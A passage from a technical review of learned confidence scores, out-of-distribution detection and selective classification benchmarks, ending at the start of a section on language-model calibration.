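Preprocessing moves every pixel value by ε in whichever direction raises c. For a small ε, the confidence logit s rises by about ε times the sum of its absolute slopes over all pixels, so preprocessing adds a measure of sensitivity to the original score. This helps if c is more sensitive for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones, and DeVries and Taylor observed larger rises for familiar images. Each image takes considerably more computation, because the method needs a backward pass for the slopes and a second forward pass for the new score.

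Preprocessing barely changed c's results on SVHN, but it improved them for all three networks on CIFAR-10. With preprocessing, c had a lower false positive rate than ODIN in five of the six cases. The exception was DenseNet on CIFAR-10, where 7.8% of the unfamiliar images passed as familiar with ODIN and 16.2% did with c.

DeVries and Taylor chose ε for both ODIN and c by trying many values on 1,000 held-out images from each unfamiliar dataset. Both detectors were therefore tuned to the kinds of unfamiliar image they were tested on, and a developer who can't predict what will turn up in use has no such sample. The results in the plain c column don't depend on ε, and they still beat tuned ODIN's in the same five cases, though only narrowly for WideResNet and VGG13 on CIFAR-10. This comparison is stronger evidence for the method than the one with preprocessing.

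### Setting the threshold without unfamiliar examples

A detector also needs a value for its threshold, δ. A developer who has some unfamiliar examples can pick the value with the lowest detection error. If none are available, the developer can set δ to reject a fixed share of familiar images, say 5%, but won't know how many unfamiliar ones will pass.

DeVries and Taylor proposed using the network's mistakes as stand-ins for unfamiliar inputs. The developer finds the threshold δ that best separates right from wrong predictions on held-out familiar images, then uses it to detect unfamiliar inputs. The table shows the detection errors on CIFAR-10 and the pooled unfamiliar images for both ways of choosing δ.

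| Network | Score | Threshold from unfamiliar images | Threshold from mistakes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DenseNet | Maximum softmax | 11.6% | 11.8% |
| DenseNet | c | 10.9% | 12.7% |
| WideResNet | Maximum softmax | 12.4% | 12.5% |
| WideResNet | c | 9.7% | 10.6% |
| VGG13 | Maximum softmax | 11.7% | 12.3% |
| VGG13 | c | 9.1% | 10.8% |

Misclassified images work reasonably well as stand-ins for unfamiliar ones with both scores, but better with the maximum softmax probability, whose detection error rises by at most 0.6 percentage points. The error for c rises by 0.9 to 1.8 points, which makes c the worse score for DenseNet. In every test, the threshold chosen from misclassified images was higher than the best threshold for detecting unfamiliar images, so it rejected more familiar images than necessary. DeVries and Taylor call this threshold conservative, and it suits a system that should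 also catch ordinary errors.

Accurate networks make few mistakes that can be used to set the threshold. DenseNet misclassified 4.39% of CIFAR-10's test images. At that rate, it would misclassify only about 44 of 1,000 held-out images, so the threshold could vary a good deal from one held-out set to another.

Detection error also treats familiar and unfamiliar inputs as equally common. If a detector makes both kinds of error 10% of the time, and 100 of 10,000 inputs are unfamiliar, it catches 90 of those and wrongly rejects 990 familiar ones. When unfamiliar inputs are rare, the best threshold is much lower than the one that minimises detection error.

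### A harder benchmark

OpenOOD v1.5, a benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, tested the confidence branch on more datasets in 2023. It divides unfamiliar images into near and far. For CIFAR-10, the near images are other small photographs of objects, from CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, and the far ones are digits, textures and scenes. ImageNet's 1,000 classes are so varied that it is hard to say what is near, so the benchmark divides the unfamiliar datasets by how difficult they were for detectors. Each figure below is an AUROC, averaged over three training runs except on ImageNet-1K.

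| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | c | Maximum softmax | ODIN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | near | 89.84% | 88.03% | 82.87% |
| CIFAR-10 | far | 92.85% | 90.73% | 87.96% |
| CIFAR-100 | near | 71.60% | 80.27% | 79.90% |
| CIFAR-100 | far | 68.90% | 77.76% | 79.28% |
| ImageNet-200 | near | 79.10% | 83.34% | 80.27% |
| ImageNet-200 | far | 90.43% | 90.13% | 91.71% |
| ImageNet-1K | near | 70.66% | 76.02% | 74.75% |
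| ImageNet-1K | far | 83.94% | 85.23% | 89.47% |

On CIFAR-10, c is still about two percentage points better than the maximum softmax probability, similar to the gains of 1.2 to 3.2 points that DeVries and Taylor found on that dataset. The improvement does not extend to tasks with more classes. On CIFAR-100, c is almost nine points worse, and on ImageNet it is roughly equal or worse.

Other methods had overtaken c even on CIFAR-10. LogitNorm, which limits the growth of logits during training, reached 92.33% on near images and 96.74% on far ones. On ImageNet-1K, ASH, which prunes and rescales the features of a trained network, reached 95.74% on far images. Zhang and colleagues found that no method was best everywhere, and ASH did badly on CIFAR-10.

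ASH and ODIN also have a practical advantage, since they work on an already trained classifier. Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026) say in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* that such methods have attracted attention because of this practicality. A confidence branch requires retraining the classifier, or at least fine-tuning it, so it would need to be clearly better to justify the extra training.

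### Why the early advantage did not carry over

Easy test images are a plausible explanation. Zhang and colleagues left out the shrunken versions of LSUN and TinyImageNet because visible artefacts make them trivial to detect. These two sets supplied 20,000 of the 48,925 pooled images in the original experiments.

However, artefacts from shrinking the images explain little of c's lead over the maximum softmax probability. With VGG13 on CIFAR-10, c reduced the false positive rate from 43.8% to 18.4% on TinyImageNet images shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels, and from 42.4% to 20.8% on patches cropped without shrinking. With DenseNet, the improvement was larger on the cropped versions of both datasets.

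Easy images and favourable tuning are more convincing explanations for ODIN's loss of its lead. In the original tests, ODIN beat the maximum softmax probability in every case. In OpenOOD v1.5, where the unfamiliar images used for tuning come from different classes than those used for testing, it is several points worse than that baseline on CIFAR-10. The two studies use different networks and measures, so tuning may not fully explain the change. But plain c never depended on this kind of tuning, and it kept its lead on CIFAR-10.

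The remaining explanation is the number of classes, or something correlated with it. The halfway example suggests one mechanism. Ten classes form 45 pairs, 100 form 4,950, and 1,000 form almost half a million. The training data can contain ambiguous examples of only a small fraction of those pairs, so a branch has little chance to learn what a mixture of two particular classes looks like. The class logits reflect the mixture without having to learn it separately.

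But the number of classes can't be the only cause, because c does much better on ImageNet-200 than on CIFAR-100, which has half as many classes. CIFAR-100 may be especially hard for a confidence branch. It has only 500 training images per class, and large networks can fit nearly all of them while still misclassifying about a quarter of new images. The branch then learns from a few training errors that may not resemble the errors the network makes later. The ImageNet-200 classifier was wrong on only 14% of new images. The four datasets differ in too many ways to separate these explanations. Training the same network on 10, 20, 50 and 100 of CIFAR-100's classes, with the same number of images per class, would help.

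### Other scores from the same network

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared 22 scores on networks trained by three methods: hints, Deep Gamblers, and ordinary training with a ConfidNet output added. The main networks were VGG-13, trained from scratch, and vision transformers, pretrained on other images and then adapted. The familiar data were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, CIFAR-100 with its classes merged into 20, and TinyImageNet.

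They sorted datasets into near, middle and far groups using distances measured with CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, rather than judging by eye. For CIFAR-10, the near group contains CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, the middle group LSUN, iSUN and SVHN, and the far group scenes and textures. They compared unfamiliar images only with familiar ones that the network had classified correctly, so that detecting ordinary mistakes would not improve a confidence score's result. In each setting, they reported the best scores whose ranks did not differ significantly from one another.

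On VGG-13, the best kind of score changed with distance:

- For ordinary mistakes, the leaders were scores based on class probabilities, including the maximum softmax probability, together with the learned confidence outputs.
- For near images, the leaders were the largest logit and the energy score, which is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits.
- For middle and far images, scores based on the geometry of the features took over. One of them, CTM, measures the angle between an image's features and the weights of the closest class.

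This pattern was broadly the same for all three training methods. Learned confidence is among the best scores only for detecting ordinary mistakes, which fits a loss that rewards the branch only for predicting mistakes on familiar images.

A score that is good at detecting unfamiliar images can be poor at finding misclassified ones. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier ranked six scores on 15 CIFAR-10 networks by how well they found misclassified images. The learned outputs had an average rank of 2.2 and the maximum softmax probability 3.1, a difference that was not significant. The energy score came last with 5.5, although it was one of the best at detecting unfamiliar images that resemble the training data.

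They attribute the change at greater distances to the largest logit and the energy score growing with the size of the feature values. A strange image that produces unusually large features can get a high score even if those features match no class well, whereas an angle does not depend on feature size. A one-layer confidence branch should have the same weakness. If the weighted sum of the features is 3 and the constant is −2, then s is 1 and c is 0.73. Doubling every feature raises s to 4 and c to 0.98.

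A score's absence from a leading group is weaker evidence than its presence, because Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier did not correct their main comparisons for the large number of pairs they tested. With a correction, the leading groups kept all their members but grew from an average of 2.8 scores to 5.0. The pattern also depends on the type of network. On the vision transformers, most of the leading scores for unfamiliar images measured how poorly an image's features fit the directions in which familiar features vary.

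Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also propose a way to choose a score without using unfamiliar examples. They measured how tightly each network's features cluster by class on its training data, along with related properties, and used these measurements to predict a shortlist of good scores. The method worked well when applied from VGG-13 to ResNet-18, another network of the same general kind. On 47 ImageNet models, however, the shortlist was about as good as a random one of the same size.

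### Strange objects in street scenes

In street scenes, a detector has to find the unfamiliar part of an otherwise familiar picture, such as a crate on the road. Angus and colleagues compared seven scores for this task, including the maximum softmax probability, ODIN and c. They trained two segmentation networks, PSPNet and DeepLabV3+, on Cityscapes, a dataset of European street scenes.

The main tests used two other datasets. SUN contains indoor and outdoor scenes, and any object without a counterpart in Cityscapes, such as a vase, counted as unfamiliar. In a dataset of Indian roads, cars counted as familiar and auto-rickshaws as unfamiliar. The researchers ignored everything else in that dataset because even its familiar classes looked different. They also used images of pure noise, including a smooth kind with large blobs of colour.

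With PSPNet, c did worse than the maximum softmax probability, the reverse of the result for whole images. The confidence map emphasises class boundaries, which hurt it especially on noise, because the network assigns most of a noise picture to a single class. With DeepLabV3+, c did much better, especially on noise, but the ranking of the methods depended on the measure. As before, the behaviour of c on very strange inputs depended on the architecture. ODIN did well throughout, helped by a temperature chosen on unfamiliar images. Angus and colleagues had removed its pixel-shifting step because that step would also have needed such images.

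Every score did much worse on this task than on whole images. In one scene, both networks labelled an auto-rickshaw as a car, and a score based on the spread of the class probabilities was about as low for the auto-rickshaw as for the real cars nearby. A confidence branch cannot learn about this mistake directly, because Cityscapes contains no auto-rickshaws for the network to mislabel.

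## Abstaining when confidence is low

Before a system can abstain on predictions with low confidence scores, someone has to choose the threshold. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* gives the example of a bank that scores loan applications with a model and passes the uncertain ones to its staff. The bank could choose the threshold to fix the coverage, the share of cases the model answers, so that employees get as many cases as they can handle. It could also set the highest error rate it will accept and let the model answer as many cases as that limit allows. A third way is to calculate the threshold from the costs of errors and abstentions.

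### When abstaining pays

The benchmark paper traces the cost-based approach to work by Chow in 1970. Suppose that a right answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs W and an abstention costs A. If an answer has a probability p of being right, giving it costs (1 − p) × W on average. Answering is therefore cheaper than abstaining when

p > 1 − A/W

If a wrong diagnosis has a loss of 100 and a referral to a doctor has a loss of 5, the system should answer only when p, the probability that its diagnosis is correct, is above 0.95. If a referral has a loss of 30, the threshold drops to 0.70. With two classes, the more likely one always has a probability of at least 0.5, so abstaining is never the better choice if its loss is more than half that of an error.

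It can be hard to quantify how bad a mistake or an abstention would be. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of an autopilot that can abstain by handing control back to the driver.

The rule also requires p to be a real probability, which DeVries and Taylor's c is not. Suppose each of the three groups in the earlier calibration example has 1,000 images. Their accuracies are 99%, 90% and 50%, and their c values are 0.91, 0.50 and 0.17. With a penalty of 1 for an error and 0.2 for an abstention, the threshold is 0.8. A system using calibrated probabilities answers the first two groups, making 110 errors and abstaining 1,000 times, for a total penalty of 310. If the developer compares c with 0.8 instead, the system answers only the first group, making 10 errors and abstaining 2,000 times, and the total penalty rises to 410.

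A developer with labelled held-out examples can avoid this mistake without calibrating c. They can compute the total cost on those examples at many thresholds and keep the threshold with the lowest total. In the example, any threshold between 0.17 and 0.50 gives the lowest total, 310. This method depends only on the ranking of the scores, as does choosing a threshold for a target coverage or error rate.

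Calibration is still useful when errors are more serious in some cases than in others. Missing an aggressive tumour is worse than mislabelling a harmless mole, so the two call for different thresholds. With calibrated probabilities, the formula gives the right threshold for each case, without a new search every time the seriousness of an error changes.

### A guaranteed error rate

If a threshold gives 1% errors on held-out data, the true error rate could still be higher, because the held-out examples may have been unusually easy. Trying many thresholds and keeping the most favourable one makes such luck more likely. Geifman and El-Yaniv therefore designed a procedure, selection with guaranteed risk, that allows for both problems. The developer chooses a target error rate and a small probability δ of exceeding it. The procedure then works as follows:

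1. Sort the held-out predictions by confidence score and use the score in the middle as a trial threshold.
2. Count the n predictions that pass the threshold and the w wrong ones among them.
3. Calculate an upper bound b on the true error rate.
4. If b is below the target, lower the threshold to answer more inputs. Otherwise, raise it. Repeat, halving the range of possible thresholds each time.

With 5,000 held-out examples, the search takes 13 trials. The bound b is the solution of

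Σⱼ₌₀ʷ C(n, j) × bʲ × (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ / 13

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j predictions out of n. The left side is the probability of seeing at most w errors among n predictions if the true error rate is b. Dividing δ by 13 keeps the chance that any of the 13 bounds is too low below δ.

The number of labelled examples limits how strict the target can be, even if the score is excellent. With no errors, the equation becomes (1 − b)ⁿ = δ / 13. For δ = 0.001, lowering the bound to 1% requires 943 accepted predictions with no errors. A bound of 0.1% would require about 9,500, which is more than the whole held-out set.

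Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the procedure on a CIFAR-10 network with 93.5% accuracy, using the maximum softmax probability as the score. They used about 5,000 images to choose the threshold and another 5,000 to test it, with δ = 0.001. For a target error of 1%, the network answered 78.6% of the test images and was wrong on 0.92% of those. For a target of 5%, it answered 96.0% and was wrong on 4.86%. The test error was below the target for all six targets they tried.

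The published bounds seem too low. At the 1% target, the network was wrong on 0.79% of the held-out images that it answered, or about 31 of 3,900. For that result, the equation gives a bound of about 1.5%, but the paper reports 0.99%. The test results are still good, but they don't show that the error rate will stay below 1% with a probability of 99.9%. A guarantee at that level would have required a higher threshold and lower coverage.

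*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* applied the procedure to 16 selective methods and found that it often failed when the target was strict. Each target was a fraction of the error rate from always predicting the most common class. When the target was a tenth of that rate, the worst method's error averaged almost three times the target, while the best method's was about a third of it. One possible reason is that the procedure returns a threshold even when no threshold has a low enough bound. It also returns the bound, so a developer should check that the bound is below the target before relying on the threshold.

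Meeting a target coverage is easier. In the same benchmark, coverage on new data rarely fell far below the target, and on datasets with more than two classes, four methods always stayed within two percentage points of it.

### When the data change

The guarantee holds only if new inputs come from the same distribution as the held-out ones. Suppose a network with the CIFAR-10 results above, which answers 78.6% of familiar images with 0.92% errors, receives 10,000 new images. Of these, 500 belong to classes it has never seen, and half of those 500 pass the threshold. The network then answers about 7,460 familiar images with 69 errors, and 250 unfamiliar ones that it must get wrong. Its overall error rate is 4.1%, about four times the target, even though its error rate on familiar images is still 0.92%.

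Jaeger and colleagues tested the procedure on corrupted images from known classes. They set thresholds for ConfidNet's score on CIFAR-100 with a target error rate of 15%, then corrupted the test images with increasing intensity. The guarantee was reliable on the original test images but began to fail as corruption increased. Smaller values of δ lead to higher thresholds, so with them the guarantee held under stronger corruption. A developer who expects such changes could therefore choose a small δ, but δ only accounts for chance in sampling, so the procedure doesn't determine how small it should be.

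A fixed threshold can fail even on inputs that look nothing like the training data. The 2024 benchmark tested classifiers on images made of random pixels, where they should abstain on every one. The best method, an ensemble of networks, answered 22% of these images on average across 20 datasets and seven coverage targets. When the training data were tissue images, most methods answered nearly all of the random images.

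### Measuring risk across all thresholds

One score may have a lower selective risk than another at 90% coverage but a higher risk at 70%. A risk-coverage curve shows the selective risk at every coverage. The table gives the curve for ten invented predictions, sorted from highest to lowest score. The fourth, eighth and tenth predictions are wrong.

| Coverage | Newly answered prediction | Errors so far | Selective risk | Errors as a share of all ten inputs |
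| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | wrong | 1 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| 50% | right | 1 | 0.20 | 0.1 |
| 60% | right | 1 | 0.17 | 0.1 |
| 70% | right | 1 | 0.14 | 0.1 |
| 80% | wrong | 2 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| 90% | right | 2 | 0.22 | 0.2 |
| 100% | wrong | 3 | 0.30 | 0.3 |

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the average selective risk over all coverages, so lower is better. Here it is 0.153. Jaeger and colleagues recommend AURC because it reflects both the classifier's accuracy and how well the score ranks its predictions. AUROC reflects only the ranking, which makes it misleading for methods that change the classifier. A method could improve its AUROC by making the classifier worse, if the extra errors are easy to detect.

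Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, found that AURC gives too much weight to errors with very high scores. Suppose ten predictions are ranked by score. An error in first place makes the selective risk 100% at 10% coverage, where the system answers only one input, then adds 50 percentage points to the risk at 20% coverage and 33 at 30%. Moving an error up past one correct prediction adds 0.1 to the AURC if the error moves from second place to first, but only 0.011 if it moves from tenth to ninth.

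They propose dividing the number of errors by the number of all inputs, answered or not, as in the last column of the table. Plotting this ratio against coverage gives the generalized risk-coverage curve, and the area under it is called the AUGRC. For the ten predictions, the AUGRC is 0.095 if we join the points with straight lines, starting from zero. Each time an error moves above a correct prediction in the confidence ranking, the area grows by the same amount, 0.01.

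The next table compares three other rankings of ten predictions.

| Ranking | Places of the wrong predictions | Accuracy | AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 and 10 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.303 | 0.100 |
| B | 5 and 6 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.149 | 0.100 |
| C | 4, 5 and 6 | 0.7 | 0.43 | 0.259 | 0.165 |

A and B have the same accuracy and AUROC, but B's AURC is half of A's. C has a worse classifier and a worse ranking than A, yet its AURC is better. A and B have the same AUGRC, and C's is worse.

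Traub and colleagues found a similar reversal on CIFAR-10. Deep Gamblers had a more accurate classifier than the Monte Carlo dropout method, and its abstain output ranked predictions better, but its AURC was worse. Most of the difference came from a few confident errors out of 446, made on ambiguous or mislabelled images. AURC can therefore penalise a score for mistakes in the test data.

Confident errors matter to someone who wants answers only for the tenth of inputs where the model is most confident. For that person, selective risk at 10% coverage is a better measure than an average over coverages they will never use.

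AUGRC can also be calculated from accuracy (acc) and AUROC alone:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × acc × (1 − acc) + (1 − acc)² / 2

If a classifier has an accuracy of 0.9 and its confidence score has an AUROC of 0.9 for separating right from wrong answers, the share of inputs that get a wrong answer the system does not catch, averaged over all coverages, is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.01 / 2 = 0.014, or 1.4%. For the same classifier, a random score would give 5% and a perfect score 0.5%. Even a perfect score lets some errors through because the system has to give some wrong answers once coverage exceeds 90%.

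### The confidence branch in FD-Shifts

FD-Shifts, the benchmark by Jaeger and colleagues, compared methods that researchers had previously tested separately. For example, no one had compared ConfidNet, Deep Gamblers and the confidence branch with one another, even though all three train an output to indicate confidence. The benchmark tested 12 scores on ordinary image networks, using the same architecture for every method on a given dataset. It held out 1,000 images per dataset for choosing settings and usually averaged five training runs.

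Jaeger and colleagues tested the scores on six datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN, iWildCam (wildlife photographs), BREEDS (ImageNet photographs grouped into 13 broad classes) and CAMELYON (microscope images of tissue). They also tested the scores on corrupted images, on new varieties of known classes, such as unfamiliar breeds of animal, and on classes the network had never seen.

The table shows the results for ordinary test images. Traub and colleagues later calculated AUGRC on the same benchmark. All values are multiplied by 1,000, and lower is better.

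| Dataset | AURC of c | AURC of maximum softmax | AUGRC of c | AUGRC of maximum softmax |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.22 | 5.62 | 4.57 | 4.93 |
| CIFAR-100 | 91.3 | 70.2 | 69.6 | 54.6 |
| SVHN | 7.27 | 4.85 | 5.56 | 3.44 |
| iWildCam | 95.8 | 62.3 | 61.7 | 48.0 |
| BREEDS | 9.71 | 8.19 | 8.24 | 6.86 |
| CAMELYON | 33.8 | 10.1 | 24.3 | 8.13 |

The confidence branch ranks first only on CIFAR-10, where it does so by both measures. Switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three methods on five of the six datasets, so the flaw in AURC matters in practice, but it does not explain why c performs badly.

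Even on CIFAR-10, where c had the lower AURC, the advantage came from the network's slightly higher accuracy rather than from better ranking by c. Both scores had an AUROC of 93.7%, but the network with the branch had an accuracy of 94.7%, compared with 94.3% for the one without it. The branch may not reliably improve accuracy, since both DeVries and Taylor and OpenOOD v1.5 found slightly lower accuracy with it on this dataset. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, c did worse than the maximum softmax probability, with an AURC of 97.5 compared with 93.0.

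On SVHN, the two networks were almost equally accurate, at 96.0% and 96.1%, so the difference comes from the ranking. The AUROC was 87.4% for c and 92.9% for the maximum softmax probability. On CAMELYON, the branch had both lower accuracy (89.7% against 94.0%) and a lower AUROC (83.7% against 89.2%). Results on CAMELYON varied a lot between training runs, so Jaeger and colleagues used ten runs there.

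On SVHN, iWildCam and CAMELYON, FD-Shifts did not use the augmentation that ensures some training errors remain, which may have put the branch at a disadvantage. But it did use Cutout on CIFAR-100, and c still did clearly worse there.

The other trained outputs had similar problems. Jaeger and colleagues conclude that none of the methods they tested beat the maximum softmax probability across a realistic range of errors. Averaging the softmax probabilities over Monte Carlo dropout often improved on it, but this takes many passes through the network for each image.

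### Trained outputs against the softmax score of the same network

A selective method can beat an ordinary classifier either because its abstention output ranks predictions better or because its training produces a more accurate network. Comparing two separately trained networks does not distinguish these two effects.

*Self-Adaptive Training* (2020), like Deep Gamblers, adds an abstain class. During training, it gradually moves the target for each image from its label towards the network's own predictions. If the network keeps giving the labelled class a low probability, the loss puts more weight on abstaining for that image. The thesis *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) explains that the targets start to move only after a delay, so that the network can learn the ordinary classes first.

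At 90% coverage on CIFAR-10, Self-Adaptive Training had a selective risk of 1.93%, compared with 2.89% for the maximum softmax probability. But its network was also more accurate before any abstention, with an error rate of 6.05% compared with 6.79%, and the softmax figures came from an earlier paper. The abstain output may also have helped, but testing this requires comparing it with the maximum softmax probability of the same network.

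*Towards Better Selective Classification* (2022) attributes the success of methods that train a selection output to the better classifiers they produce, rather than to the selection output itself. It recommends training the network with such a method, then ignoring the selection output and using the class probabilities to decide when to abstain.

*Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss* (Mishra, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports comparisons that mostly support this advice, with one clear exception. The paper tests SelectiveNet, Deep Gamblers and its own method, SYNC, on CIFAR-100, 100 classes of ImageNet, and Stanford Cars, a set of photographs of car models. The table shows each network's error rate when it gives an answer for half of the images.

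| Dataset | Training method | Network's own selection output | Maximum softmax of the same network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-100 | SelectiveNet | 10.38% | 4.18% |
| CIFAR-100 | Deep Gamblers | 13.54% | 4.40% |
| ImageNet-100 | SelectiveNet | 5.51% | 4.51% |
| ImageNet-100 | Deep Gamblers | 18.85% | 6.17% |
| ImageNet-100 | SYNC | 3.25% | 5.60% |
| Stanford Cars | SelectiveNet | 15.53% | 15.43% |
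| Stanford Cars | Deep Gamblers | 21.76% | 14.42% |
| Stanford Cars | SYNC | 15.26% | 15.17% |

The abstain output of Deep Gamblers did especially badly on ImageNet-100. Using it to leave out half of the images reduced the error rate only from 20.78% to 18.85%, so it barely distinguished right from wrong predictions. Using the same network's softmax probabilities instead reduced the error rate to 6.17%.

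Mishra and colleagues attribute SelectiveNet's weakness at low coverage to the shortage of training errors. Another likely reason is that the loss pushes the selection output towards 0 or 1 without training it to rank the accepted images. Mishra and colleagues also appear to have used one network for all coverages instead of training one for each target. At 90% coverage on CIFAR-100, the gap was much smaller, 17.66% against 16.40%.

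SYNC adds a term to SelectiveNet's loss:

μ × (g − sᵞ)²

Here g is the selection output, s is the maximum softmax probability, μ sets the weight of the term and γ changes the scale of s. The selection output is trained partly on the original loss and partly to match the softmax score.

On ImageNet-100, SYNC's selection output clearly beat the softmax score of the same network. It also beat the best softmax result from the other networks, 4.51%, so its advantage does not depend on SYNC having made its own softmax score worse. This is evidence that a trained output can add something, but it is weak support for learning confidence without the softmax score, because SYNC's selection output learned to imitate that score.

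On CIFAR-100, the main comparison for SYNC uses γ = 0.5 for the selection output and γ = 2.5 for the softmax score, and these are two different networks. A separate test compares both scores with γ held fixed. At 70% coverage, the softmax score had the lower error rate for every γ tested:

| γ | SYNC's selection output | Maximum softmax of the same network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 9.31% | 8.99% |
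| 1 | 10.00% | 8.60% |
| 2.5 | 14.04% | 8.13% |

*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* tests 18 methods on 20 image datasets and 24 tabular datasets. It reports relative error, which is a method's error rate divided by the error rate of always predicting the most common class, so that easy and hard datasets count equally. On problems with more than two classes, the maximum softmax probability of a single network had a relative error of 0.197 at 99% coverage and 0.127 at 70%. A method that trains a separate model to predict the classifier's loss had a relative error of 0.256 at both coverage levels, so abstaining on more inputs did not reduce its error.

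An ensemble had the best average rank at every coverage. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* describes its score as the highest of the averaged class probabilities. The ensemble's relative error was 0.182 at 99% coverage and 0.117 at 70%, a modest improvement given that it requires training ten networks instead of one. At each coverage, between 8 and 14 methods were statistically indistinguishable from the best. The benchmark therefore does not show that the softmax score is always better than a trained output, but a developer would need a good reason to choose a more complicated method.

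### Who gets an answer

Abstaining when confidence falls below a fixed threshold can increase a classifier's average accuracy while making it less accurate for some groups.

| Group | Accuracy without abstention | People who get an answer | Wrong answers | Accuracy with abstention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 95% | 800 | 8 | 99% |
| B | 70% | 400 | 140 | 65% |
| Both | 82.5% | 1,200 | 148 | 87.7% |

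Overall accuracy rises by about five percentage points, but the accuracy gap between the groups widens from 25 points to 34. Group B loses accuracy because 47% of its wrong predictions pass the threshold, compared with 37% of its right ones. This could happen if the classifier relies on a feature that predicts well in group A but is misleading in group B, which would lead to confident mistakes in group B. The gap can also widen when both groups become more accurate, if group A gains more.

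A good overall AUROC and a guaranteed error rate can both hide this problem, because they describe the whole population. A developer can check each group separately or choose a threshold for each, but needs enough labelled examples from every group. By the earlier calculation, guaranteeing an error rate of at most 1% with δ = 0.001 requires more than 900 accepted examples per group, even if the model gets all of them right.

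Groups can also differ in how often they get an answer. The 2024 benchmark measured this on seven two-class datasets in which the rarer class made up at most a quarter of the examples. At 70% coverage, the rarer class's share of the answered cases was less than half its share of the data for 11 of the 18 methods. For SelectiveNet, the ratio of the two shares was 0.375. If 200 of 1,000 patients have a disease, a system with that ratio and 70% coverage answers about 26% of the patients with the disease and 81% of the others.

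Whether this is harmful depends on what happens after an abstention. It may be good for patients with a disease to see a doctor more often. But the benchmark paper warns that in lending, employees who mostly receive bad applicants from the model may start to treat every abstention as a sign of a bad applicant.

Two methods in the benchmark largely avoided the imbalance. They abstain when the probability of the rarer class falls between two limits, rather than using a single confidence threshold. The limits are set to preserve the classifier's ability to separate the classes. At 70% coverage, the rarer class's share was between 99.7% and 105% of its original value. Both methods work only with two classes, and they balance the classes that the model predicts, so they do not necessarily treat groups such as men and women equally.

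## Learned confidence in language models

A language model can abstain by writing "I don't know", and it can also write how confident it is. These statements are harder to train and check than the confidence scores of an image classifier, which picks from a fixed list of classes. The correct answer to a question can often be worded in many ways, so a person or a program has to judge whether the model's answer is correct.

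### The probability of a sentence

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes a probability for each possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of that exact wording, which can be lower than the probability that the model gives the same answer in any wording. Suppose a model asked to name the first US president writes "George Washington" 50% of the time, "Washington" 30% and "John Adams" 20%. The model answers correctly 80% of the time, although its most likely wording has a probability of only 50%.

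Adding up the probabilities of all the wordings of an answer would show how often the model gives that answer, but not how likely the answer is to be true. A model that has learned a common misconception may repeat it almost every time. *Inside-Out* (2025) points out that a model can also give a wrong answer despite assigning a higher probability to a right one, because it chooses one token at a time.

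Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, used multiple-choice questions so that the model's probability would not be split between different wordings of the same answer. The prompt lists all the options, and the model answers with a single letter. Their largest models were well calibrated in this format.

When a model reasons in writing before it answers, the reasoning usually settles on an answer, so the model then writes that answer with high probability even if the reasoning was poor. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) measured this on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. The average probability of the answer's tokens had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.36. Its AUROC for separating right from wrong answers was 0.72, the best of all the scores compared, so the small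 differences between these high probabilities were still informative.

Grading also introduces errors. The simplest grader checks whether an answer matches a list of accepted wordings. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026), a person aided by suggestions from ChatGPT reviewed 62 answers that such a grader had marked wrong and judged 40 of them correct. The sample was not random, so this result does not estimate the grader's error rate. A confidence output trained on such labels partly learns to predict the grader's mistakes.

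### Predicting correctness from internal activations

Kadavath and colleagues tested two confidence scores. The first, P(True), is the probability the model assigns to "True" when asked whether a proposed answer to a question is true. It requires no extra training. The second, P(IK), for "I know", comes from an additional output that estimates, before the model answers, how likely it is to answer correctly. To train this output, the researchers sampled and graded 30 answers to each question.

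If 21 of the 30 answers are right, the question has 21 labels of 1 and 9 labels of 0, and the best output is 0.7. Repeated sampling gives each question a graded target. An image classifier's single prediction on a training image can't do this because it is either right or wrong.

P(IK) is the closest counterpart to DeVries and Taylor's confidence branch because both add an output to features that the main network already computes. But training P(IK) requires a grader to mark answers right or wrong, while the confidence branch learns from hints and a penalty.

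After training on trivia questions alone, P(IK) also helped predict which arithmetic, programming and story-completion tasks the model would get right, but it was poorly calibrated on them. It rose when the prompt included a relevant document or a useful hint for a mathematics problem, although the training prompts had contained neither.

The confidence score might reflect only how hard a question is in general, rather than anything about the particular model. Kadavath and colleagues tested this with two models of similar ability trained on different text. Each model was somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's. The effect was small, so general difficulty probably accounts for much of the score.

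More recent studies often use a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the model's internal activations and leaves the model unchanged. Such a probe is about as simple as a one-layer confidence branch. Damani and colleagues trained a linear probe on correct-or-wrong labels for HotpotQA, and its AUROC was only 0.55. A second language model, trained to judge the first one's answers, reached 0.66 but required roughly twice the computation.

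### Stating a probability in words

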